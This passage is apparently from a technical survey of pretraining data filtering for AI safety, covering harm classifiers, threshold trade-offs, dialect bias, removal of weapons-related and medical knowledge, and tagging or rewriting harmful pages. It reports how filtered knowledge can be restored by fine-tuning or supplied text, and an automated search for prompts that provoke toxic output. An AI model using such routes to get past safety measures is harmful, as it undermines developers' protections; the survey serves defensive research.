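A page about preventing suicide uses much the same vocabulary as a page that romanticises suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the usual choice between safe and toxic with three labels. A toxic page promotes a harm or helps someone commit it. A topical page discusses the harm neutrally, as a news report or a medical guide would. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm. Each page gets one label for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

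The distinction depends largely on intent. The rubric counts malicious health disinformation as toxic, but someone who sincerely recommends vacuuming up mercury isn't malicious, so an annotator could easily label the page safe even though the advice is dangerous.

Harmful pages are rare, so a random sample would have contained few for the experts to label. Mendu and colleagues first had GPT-4o search a million random pages for anything remotely related to the five harms, which left about 50,000. They chose a varied set from these and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two experts labelled every page independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

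The team then wrote a longer prompt with guidelines and worked examples, and compared GPT-4o's labels with the experts'. GPT-4o identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, had 80% precision but only 51% recall. The prompt worked poorly with other language models, and recall fell to 23% with Gemma 2 27B, so a developer who changes the annotating model has to test the prompt again.

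GPT-4o labelled three million pages with this prompt. Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer on about a quarter of a million of them. HarmFormer is a classifier with 149 million parameters that reads up to 1,024 tokens. The table gives F1 scores for the toxic label.

| Kind of harm | GPT-4o compared with experts | HarmFormer compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 67% | 51% |
| Ideological harm | 67% | 61% |
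| Sexual content | 88% | 91% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 76% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 69% | 88% |
| Any toxic content | 83% | 85% |

HarmFormer's scores, like the FineWeb-Edu classifier's, only measure agreement with a language model. This matters most for self-inflicted harm, where HarmFormer reproduces GPT-4o's labels well, but the experts agreed with only 59% of GPT-4o's toxic labels. HarmFormer has probably learned many of those mistakes. For hate and violence, the main difficulty was news pages that report a hateful act without endorsing it.

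Errors can also accumulate from one step to the next. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages that experts called toxic, and HarmFormer found 81% of the pages that GPT-4o called toxic. If the errors were independent, HarmFormer would find about 64% of the pages that experts would have flagged, plus any it caught that GPT-4o missed. On short texts from OpenAI's moderation test, which has its own labels, HarmFormer had 84% recall but 64% precision.

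GPT-4o's labels also give a rough estimate of how much toxic and topical text existing corpora contain. It labelled 4.1% of Common Crawl pages and 3.9% of FineWeb pages toxic, so FineWeb's filters had hardly changed the share of toxic pages. It labelled 10.6% of FineWeb pages topical, compared with 3.4% of Common Crawl pages. A filter that removed every FineWeb page on a harmful subject would therefore remove nearly three topical pages for each toxic one. Mendu and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered text, so their results don't show how much safer such a model would be.

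### Base rates and thresholds

HarmFormer's precision would probably be lower on ordinary web pages than in its test. The team left out many safe pages to balance the data, and precision depends on how common harmful pages are.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pages and 1% of them are harmful. A classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless pages. It removes 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful pages. It also removes 5% of the 990,000 harmless ones, which is 49,500 pages. Of the 58,500 pages it removes, only about 15% are harmful, and 1,000 harmful pages remain in the corpus. In general,

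$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1 - p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of pages that are harmful, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. If half the pages were harmful, as they might be in a balanced test set, the same classifier would have a precision of about 95%.

The developer can change the balance by raising the threshold to flag fewer pages or lowering it to flag more. The middle row of the table repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same classifier.

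| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful pages removed | Harmless pages removed | Precision | Harmful pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 1% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% | 3,000 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 1,000 |
| Low | 98% | 15% | 9,800 | 148,500 | 6% | 200 |

Unless the classifier perfectly separates harmful pages from harmless ones, any threshold will keep some harmful pages, remove some harmless ones, or both. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse. A low threshold might make sense for instructions on making a nerve agent, and a high one for crude jokes.

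Losing 49,500 harmless pages out of a million may matter more than the number suggests, because the false alarms tend to be pages that look harmful, such as medical advice, crime reporting and safety warnings. A model may need these pages to discuss a danger sensibly. Developers can limit the damage by sending only the flagged pages to a slower and more accurate classifier, by labelling individual tokens so that they can keep the rest of a page, or by keeping the whole page with a warning tag.

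For quality scores, by contrast, a higher threshold removes more text. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering the FineWeb-Edu threshold from 3 to 2 increases the data from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it best balanced performance on knowledge and reasoning tests with performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

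A strict threshold can also leave too little text. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a developer who wanted to train on as many would have to go through FineWeb-Edu more than eleven times or accept pages with lower scores. DCLM keeps the top 10%, which fixes the amount of data in advance but would still keep 10% of a corpus if every page in it were bad.

### Whose text counts as good or toxic?

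A quality classifier can be accurate on its test data and still favour some people's writing over others'. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. Like DCLM's filter, it learned from examples of good text, taken from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and other text, taken from random web pages. The rebuilt filter classified about 92% of its test text correctly.

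The researchers then applied the filter to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, were more likely to count as high quality. The filter's input included no information about the schools, so the differences must come from the words in the articles. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9.

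The newspapers all used the same website template, so they don't represent every US school. The results also don't show that the filter was wrong about any particular article, since a professional editor might have some of the same preferences. But the filter's scores didn't match other plausible measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary awards. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus suits every purpose, and that every choice of reference text involves a language ideology, a set of often unspoken assumptions about which language is good.

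FineWeb-Edu uses a rubric instead of reference texts, but it may have a similar effect. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. On tweets in African American English, perplexity was 247 for the model trained on FineWeb and 575 for the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. On a comparison set labelled "white", the figures were 99 and 192. Some increase on both sets is unsurprising because tweets don't look much like school material, but the increase was proportionally larger for African American English.

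Harm filters raise a related question about the people a text describes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl. They found the names of people in the text and used Wikidata, a public database, to look up each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. They then measured what share of the mentions of each group the filters removed:

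| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

Each of the five harm filters in the study removed mentions of a group of women at the highest rate, although the difference for Perspective API was tiny. This is partly because the Western women whose mentions the filters removed most often were pornographic actors, and many developers would want to remove those pages. The study covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, and it counts mentions of women, not writing by them. It is therefore good evidence that harm filters change who appears in a corpus, but weaker evidence that the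 change is unfair.

The choice of harm filter also matters, because filters often disagree. Another toxicity classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. Quality filters were a poor substitute for harm filters. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but more than 90% of those that the harm filters flagged, so flagged sentences made up a slightly larger share of the remaining text.

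A developer could check for these effects by measuring removal rates for different groups and dialects before choosing a threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets. They found that such checks were rare and that recent reports tended to disclose less about their filters. One exception was Dolma, an open corpus whose developers tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

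## What happens when text labelled harmful is removed?

The effect of a harm filter depends on what its label covers. Toxicity (insults, slurs and threats) is a way of writing that appears in text on any subject, while instructions for making a weapon are knowledge that few pages contain. Filtering out toxic text has made models less abusive, but also worse at handling minority dialects and recognising abuse. Filtering out dangerous knowledge has worked better so far. The models still perform fairly poorly on the subject after some retraining, though they can use the information if it is in the prompt.

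### Filtering out toxic text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus, after removing every document that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold. Each model then generated 25 continuations of each web passage it was given. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored as toxic.

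| Toxicity threshold | Documents kept | After a toxic passage | After a non-toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic. Checking the unfiltered model's output worked better than the strictest training filter. The researchers generated up to four candidates for each continuation and kept one that a separate classifier rated as harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. This reduced the two figures to 31% and 5%.

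The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss was about the same as an unfiltered model's with less than a third of the parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

Removing text labelled harmful raised the model's loss more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and more on sentences about actresses than on sentences about actors. The classifier's high toxicity scores also became less reliable. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that received them to be harmless. With the strictest filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

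In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) traced this kind of bias to the labels. Crowd workers are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in text labelled toxic. A classifier can easily learn to treat the dialect or the words themselves as toxic.

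Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 after pretraining, so their results are only indirect evidence about filtering a corpus. One of their methods used a toxicity classifier to steer the model's output during generation. This method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in White-aligned English but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, and stronger detoxification widened the gap.

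Two years later, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that removing toxic text can also make a model worse at recognising abuse, which a developer may need it to do, for example to moderate a forum. Among the paper's models with 1.5 billion parameters, the most heavily filtered ones wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The best model on every test of identifying toxic text was trained on data from which an inverse filter had removed the *least* toxic documents.

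Toxicity filtering also hurt skills unrelated to toxicity. Removing the most toxic 24% of C4 lowered average results on question answering by 2.0%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the smaller amount of data may be responsible, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 27% of the corpus raised the average by 1.2%. Some toxic text is well written. In the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources, the books had high quality scores and unusually large amounts of profanity and sexual content.

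These are old experiments on small models, and all three relied on labels from online comments. Better labels might reduce the harm to minority dialects, but they would be less likely to restore a model's ability to recognise toxic text, since a perfect toxicity filter would remove all the toxic examples the model could learn from.

### Filtering out knowledge of weapons

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to keep knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of a model. They first compared six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents for testing, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and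 needed little enough compute to run over the whole corpus.

The researchers then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on the same number of filtered documents. They tested both on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to such weapons. Filtering cut accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because a model that guesses among four options gets 25% right:

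$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The filter lowered the model's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, a third of the margin by which it had exceeded random guessing. Each accuracy figure is uncertain by 0.4 points either way. If both were at the ends of their ranges, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%. The filter caused no significant drop in tests of prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. But the unfiltered model's score on the subject was already low, so it is hard to tell how well the same filter would work on a model that scores highly.

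Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step made the filter worse, although Sonnet had been the best classifier in the first test. The model trained on data filtered with both steps had a slightly higher CBRN score than the model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the model-written documents in the test. A good F1 score is therefore weak evidence that a filter works. Training a model on the filtered data is a much better test, but it takes far more compute.

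### Can someone put the knowledge back?

Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether further training could restore what the filter had kept out. That question matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues studied it using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They chose to remove text about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could publish the models and most details of the method.

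The filter has two stages. First, documents are checked against a blocklist of key terms that Llama 3.3 70B extracted from 24,453 scientific papers. EleutherAI's blog post on the project, *Deep Ignorance*, gives the list's length as about 6,000 terms. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the corpus without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, which separates documents about the unwanted subject from those that merely share its vocabulary. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

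In the main experiments, the researchers preferred removing too much text to removing too little. For the first 500 billion tokens of training, they used only the blocklist and dropped every document it flagged, about 8% of the total. The final 50 billion tokens were higher-quality and more specialised text. For one version of the model, they again filtered this text with the blocklist alone, and for another they used the classifier to restore some of the flagged documents.

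Both versions scored close to chance on the biology part of WMDP when the answer options weren't shown side by side. Performance on other subjects hardly changed, although EleutherAI reports a slight drop on MMLU for the stricter version. The researchers were surprised that removing so much harmless text did so little damage, and concluded that removing too little is the more common danger.

They then fine-tuned the models on papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models regained some of the knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered one. They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal activity when an unwanted subject comes up. A little fine-tuning on the same papers undid circuit breaking, and so did fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning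 on the Wikipedia articles had no effect on the filtered models.

In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be scarcer than computing power. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to compile, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The protection is therefore strongest against people with little expertise or money.

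The effect of filtering largely disappears when the information is in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, a model trained on filtered data did little better than guessing. With the right abstract in the prompt, it scored close to the unfiltered model. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented the model from using supplied text in this way, but no combination the researchers tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

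This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. EleutherAI points out that the company could use the same filtered model for everyone and give only trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive biology.

### A subject is easier to remove than a tone

O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models were not consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suggest that a model can learn to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests from many kinds of text, because neither requires precise knowledge. A scientific fact, by contrast, is precise and appears in only a few documents, so removing them leaves the model with nowhere else to learn it.

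The researchers offer this as speculation, but it fits the toxicity results and may explain why some developers prefer to keep toxic text and label it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Labelling individual tokens

A document filter must keep or reject a whole page. If it targets medical text, a long article on the history of a port may contain two sentences about treating cholera. Keeping the article leaves those sentences in the training data, and rejecting it also removes the history. Small fragments can matter, since GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in its mostly English training data. When harmful pages are rare, a document filter may also remove several harmless pages for each harmful one.

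In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) labelled individual tokens. They could only train small models, which have no dangerous abilities to measure, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They aimed to train a model with as little medical knowledge as possible while preserving its knowledge of biology.

Nobody had a large set of medical labels for individual tokens, so they made one with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable subject. The labelling had four steps:

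1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each of about 16,000 features found in Google's Gemma 2 9B model.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 marked each description as medical or non-medical. After discarding descriptions that matched their features poorly, the researchers had 600 medical features.
3. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average. Requiring two reduced false alarms from broad health features, which also respond to biochemistry.
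4. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one medical feature was active on it at all. Repeating this step extends the label from "catheter" to the whole of "insert the catheter".

Running a model with 9 billion parameters over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used it to label a sample of papers and web pages, then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of the tokens, half of them medical. The classifier uses the text after a word as well as the text before it, because "mercury" may be followed by "poisoning" or by "orbits the Sun". It combines two small language models, one that processes text left to right and one right to left, and a linear formula turns their combined output into a probability.

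On web pages, the final classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, some of which are wrong.

The researchers used the labels in two ways. Both change the pretraining sum for a text of $m$ tokens to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \log \Pr_{\theta}(x_i \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

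where $w_i$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With masking, this is the only change. The model never practises predicting medical tokens, but it still reads them as context for the words that follow, and may learn something from them. With removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each medical token. The model never sees the medical words, but has to learn from sentences with gaps.

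### How much medicine did the models lose?

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They expressed the effect of filtering as a slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered one on medical text with about 0.014% of the compute, and the document-filtered one with about 3%. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

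The figure of 7,000 needs some caution. The largest model used less than 7,000 times as much computing as the smallest, so the estimate seems to depend on extending a trend line below the smallest model. Loss is also a favourable measure for masking, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge, because masking acts on it directly.

They therefore also tested the largest models with questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, but scores outside biology and medicine held up. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' answers to common health questions. The paper gives the drop in correctness for token-filtered models as a factor of 10 in one part and up to 20 in another. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Document filtering damaged the answers less.

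In a separate comparison using models with 521 million parameters, the researchers removed between 3% and 50% of tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. The researchers compared filtering with RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. Bringing a 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the unfiltered model's loss on medical text took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

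That last figure is much less impressive than the result of O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered documents. Medicine is a far larger subject than theirs, and many pages that pass a document filter probably still contain scattered remarks about health. The two projects also compared filtering against different methods and measured recovery differently.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, slowed recovery further. Between ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, they added steps that train the model to predict medical text less accurately. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, a 1-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved with model size.

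### Refusing questions on an unfamiliar subject

A developer would still want a filtered model to decline dangerous questions instead of inventing answers. Filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it, so a model without medical knowledge might likewise be bad at refusing medical questions. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests.

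The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model was poor at distinguishing health questions from ordinary requests, and refused both almost equally often.

Rathi and Radford attribute this result to the task, which only requires the model to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, medical words are nearly new to the model, so they stand out. Toxic language is different because the same words also occur in harmless text. A model trained on a corpus without toxic documents has still been trained on most of the vocabulary, and must use context to tell whether a particular use is abusive. The familiarity explanation would also account for the poor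 result with document filtering, since pages that pass the filter still contain scattered medical words.

To check the explanation, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal representations. The classifiers separated medical tokens from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but in the filtered models they did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but couldn't easily train it to refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another. If the model's refusals depend on how unfamiliar a topic is, it might also refuse harmless questions about obscure subjects, and a test with ordinary requests wouldn't reveal that.

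### Flipped, coarse and weak labels

Labels for dangerous text would probably be worse than labels for medical text, because fewer people can judge dangerous text and fewer examples of it exist. Rathi and Radford degraded their labels in three ways.

In the first test, they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, so that medical tokens stayed in and useful ones dropped out. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ and a label flips with probability $r$, the share of wrong labels is

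$$e = 1 - a(1 - r) - r(1 - a)$$

The first product is the chance that a right label stays as it is, and the second is the chance that a flip corrects a wrong one. The classifier had an $a$ of 0.89, so 11% of its labels were wrong before any flipping. Flipping one label in twenty raises this to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the error rate was high.

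A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all the medical tokens along with many useful ones, but a large enough model can still learn the useful material from what is left. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping useful knowledge as the models grew. It also made every model worse at predicting the text the researchers wanted to keep, so this approach suits developers with plenty of data and computing power.

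Coarse labels worked surprisingly well. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. A token classifier trained on these labels was only slightly worse than one trained on the autoencoder's labels, although the gap in filtering grew with model size. This is encouraging for subjects where no suitable autoencoder features exist, because a language model can label sentences fairly cheaply.

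For the last test, a weak classifier with 13 million parameters labelled new text, and the researchers trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier did better than the weak one when trained on token labels, but consistently worse when trained on document labels. One possible reason is that errors have more chance to average out over millions of labelled tokens than over tens of thousands of labelled documents.

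### Larger models and other fields

Nobody has published a comparable test on a model close in size to the leading ones. Filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or work it out from harmless science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both possibilities as open questions.

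It is also unclear whether the findings apply outside ordinary language. Developers of biological models already filter their data. Evo 2, for example, was trained on genomes, but not those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) sets out to measure how much computing it takes to restore a capability that filtering has removed.

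Companies have published little about their filters. In 2025, EleutherAI observed that developers who reported filtering for safety did not describe their methods, how much they removed or what effect it had. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters for personal data and for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

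Filtering is hardest when the harmful and useful knowledge are much the same. People who defend computer networks need to understand how attackers break in, so removing all text about hacking would also remove what defenders need to learn. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. Most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so the company could add the missing material to a filtered model later without retraining it from scratch.

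## What happens when labelled text is kept and tagged or rewritten?

Filtering out toxic text makes a model less likely to generate abuse, but Longpre and colleagues found that it also makes the model worse at recognising abuse. Developers can instead keep the text and label it, hoping the model will learn from it without imitating it. They can insert the label into the text as a tag, or use it to choose which passages another model should rewrite.

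### Good and bad tags

Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with several other ways of using the same labels. Sentences or lines of code whose score reaches a threshold get a "good" tag in front of them, and the rest get a "bad" tag. For a document of $n$ sentences, training then maximises

$$\log \pi_{\theta}(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $x^i$ is a sentence and $c^i$ is its tag. This is ordinary pretraining on a slightly longer text. When developers later want good text, they put the good tag at the start and let the model continue.

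Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents. Leaving a random 1% of sentences untagged slightly improved the model's general predictions and barely affected how much unwanted text it wrote.

Filtering and weighting only change how much a sentence counts. Unlikelihood training goes further and trains the model not to write the bad sentences. It maximises

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{good}} \log \pi_{\theta}(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{bad}} \sum_{j} \log\big(1 - \pi_{\theta}(x^i_j \mid \text{earlier text})\big)$$

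Here $x^{<i}$ is everything before sentence $i$, and $x^i_j$ is the $j$-th token of sentence $i$. The left-hand sum is normal pretraining on the good sentences. The right-hand sum grows as the model gives less probability to the tokens of the bad sentences, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The comparison also included two weighting methods. Reward-weighted regression weights each sentence by $\exp(R/\beta)$. Advantage-weighted regression replaces the score $R$ with $R - V$, where $V$ is the score the model predicts at that point in the text, so a sentence counts for more if it scores higher than predicted.

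### Six ways to train on two sentences

Suppose a document consists of a warning and an insult: "Sweeping mercury breaks it into smaller drops. Only a moron would use a broom." A toxicity classifier scores the warning 0 and the insult −0.9. For the last row, suppose the model predicted −0.1 for the warning and −0.5 for the insult. The scores are invented, but Korbak and colleagues did use $\beta = 1$ for toxicity.

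| Method | The warning | The insult |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | Weight 1 | Weight 1 |
| Filtering by document | Weight 0 | Weight 0 |
| Conditional training | Weight 1, after a good tag | Weight 1, after a bad tag |
| Unlikelihood | Weight 1 | Training lowers every token's probability |
| Reward-weighted regression | Weight 1 | Weight 0.41 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weight 1.11 | Weight 0.67 |

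The document's average score is −0.45, so a filter with any stricter threshold removes both the warning and the insult. Unlikelihood training keeps the warning but also makes harmless words such as "use a broom" less likely, because they appear in a bad sentence. Both weighting methods still train the model to write the insult, only less strongly. With conditional training, the model can learn from the insult that brooms are a bad idea, while the tag separates this kind of sentence from the kind developers will ask for.

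### Results on toxicity, personal data and code

The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the official style guide. Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens per task. They then had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt.

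The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. However, the same classifier scored the models' output and labelled the training data. If it wrongly rated a dialect as toxic, the model would learn to avoid that dialect and its toxicity score would fall. A sentence also got the good tag only if the classifier put its chance of being toxic below about 0.06%, so many sentences with the bad tag must have been harmless.

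Filtering ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text on every task. But on personal information and code, it moved the model's predictions further from GPT-3's than any other method did, and the researchers used this distance as a rough measure of lost ability. The two weighting methods reduced unwanted text only a little, as expected for toxicity, because $\beta = 1$ is too mild to act as a filter. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity and poorly on the other two tasks.

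Conditional training offered the best overall compromise and slightly beat standard pretraining on LAMBADA, a test of last-word prediction. But on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, only filtering matched standard pretraining, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem.

The researchers also had InstructGPT search for prompts that would provoke bad output, using the most successful prompts from earlier rounds as examples. After ten rounds, the worst prompt for the standard model produced text with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditionally trained model. That is a large improvement, but it is still about 150 times the conditionally trained model's average without a prompt. The scores of every method were still rising when the search stopped.

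### Tags from the start or only near the end

Most developers add preference labels after pretraining, so Korbak and colleagues tested whether tags would work just as well if introduced later. They took models that had completed half or nine-tenths of standard pretraining and used tagged text for the rest. The model with tags from the start produced 0.0013 detected items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model with tags in the second half and 0.0023 for the model with tags in the last tenth. After one round of adversarial prompts, the model with tags in the last tenth leaked as much as the fully tagged model did after ten.

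The researchers conclude that learning good behaviour from the start is better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the models that started on tagged text earlier also trained on much more of it. Introducing new tags also disrupted the late starters for about 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run. But even that run used a tenth of the training tokens, far more than fine-tuning normally gets. The result is therefore good evidence that a small amount of tagged text at the end is a poor substitute for starting earlier, but weaker evidence that the early tokens matter more than the late ones.

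### Rewriting harmful pages

Tagging leaves the harmful text unchanged. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined tagging with rewriting and used larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters. A language model first scored web pages from 0 (safe for everyone) to 5 (hate speech, threats or instructions for illegal acts). The rubric puts mild unqualified medical advice at 2 and detailed advice that could lead to harm at 4, so a page that recommends vacuuming up mercury could plausibly get either score.

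It isn't entirely clear which model produced the original labels. In their 2025 preprint, Maini and colleagues credit GPT-4 in the abstract, experts in one passage and GPT-4o-mini in another. They don't name an annotator in the abstract of the published version. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) attribute the scores to GPT-4o-mini in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. All five of them worked on the earlier paper, so this is probably right.

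To score the whole corpus, the team used a 7-billion-parameter language model and a smaller trained classifier, and took the higher of the two scores. This catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones. In a trial, Maini and colleagues found that one rejected scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, raised a false alarm over an article about motorised sunglasses. It gave the article a 4 for suggesting self-harm, apparently because the article opened with a joke about the end of the world.

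The treatment of a page depended on its score:

- Pages with a score of 0 stayed as they were.
- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in one of 12 styles, such as a podcast or a textbook chapter. It had to keep the main ideas, explain why they were sensitive and make every sentence safe to read alone.
- Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which somebody makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. Llama then turned these conversations into articles with a moral lesson.

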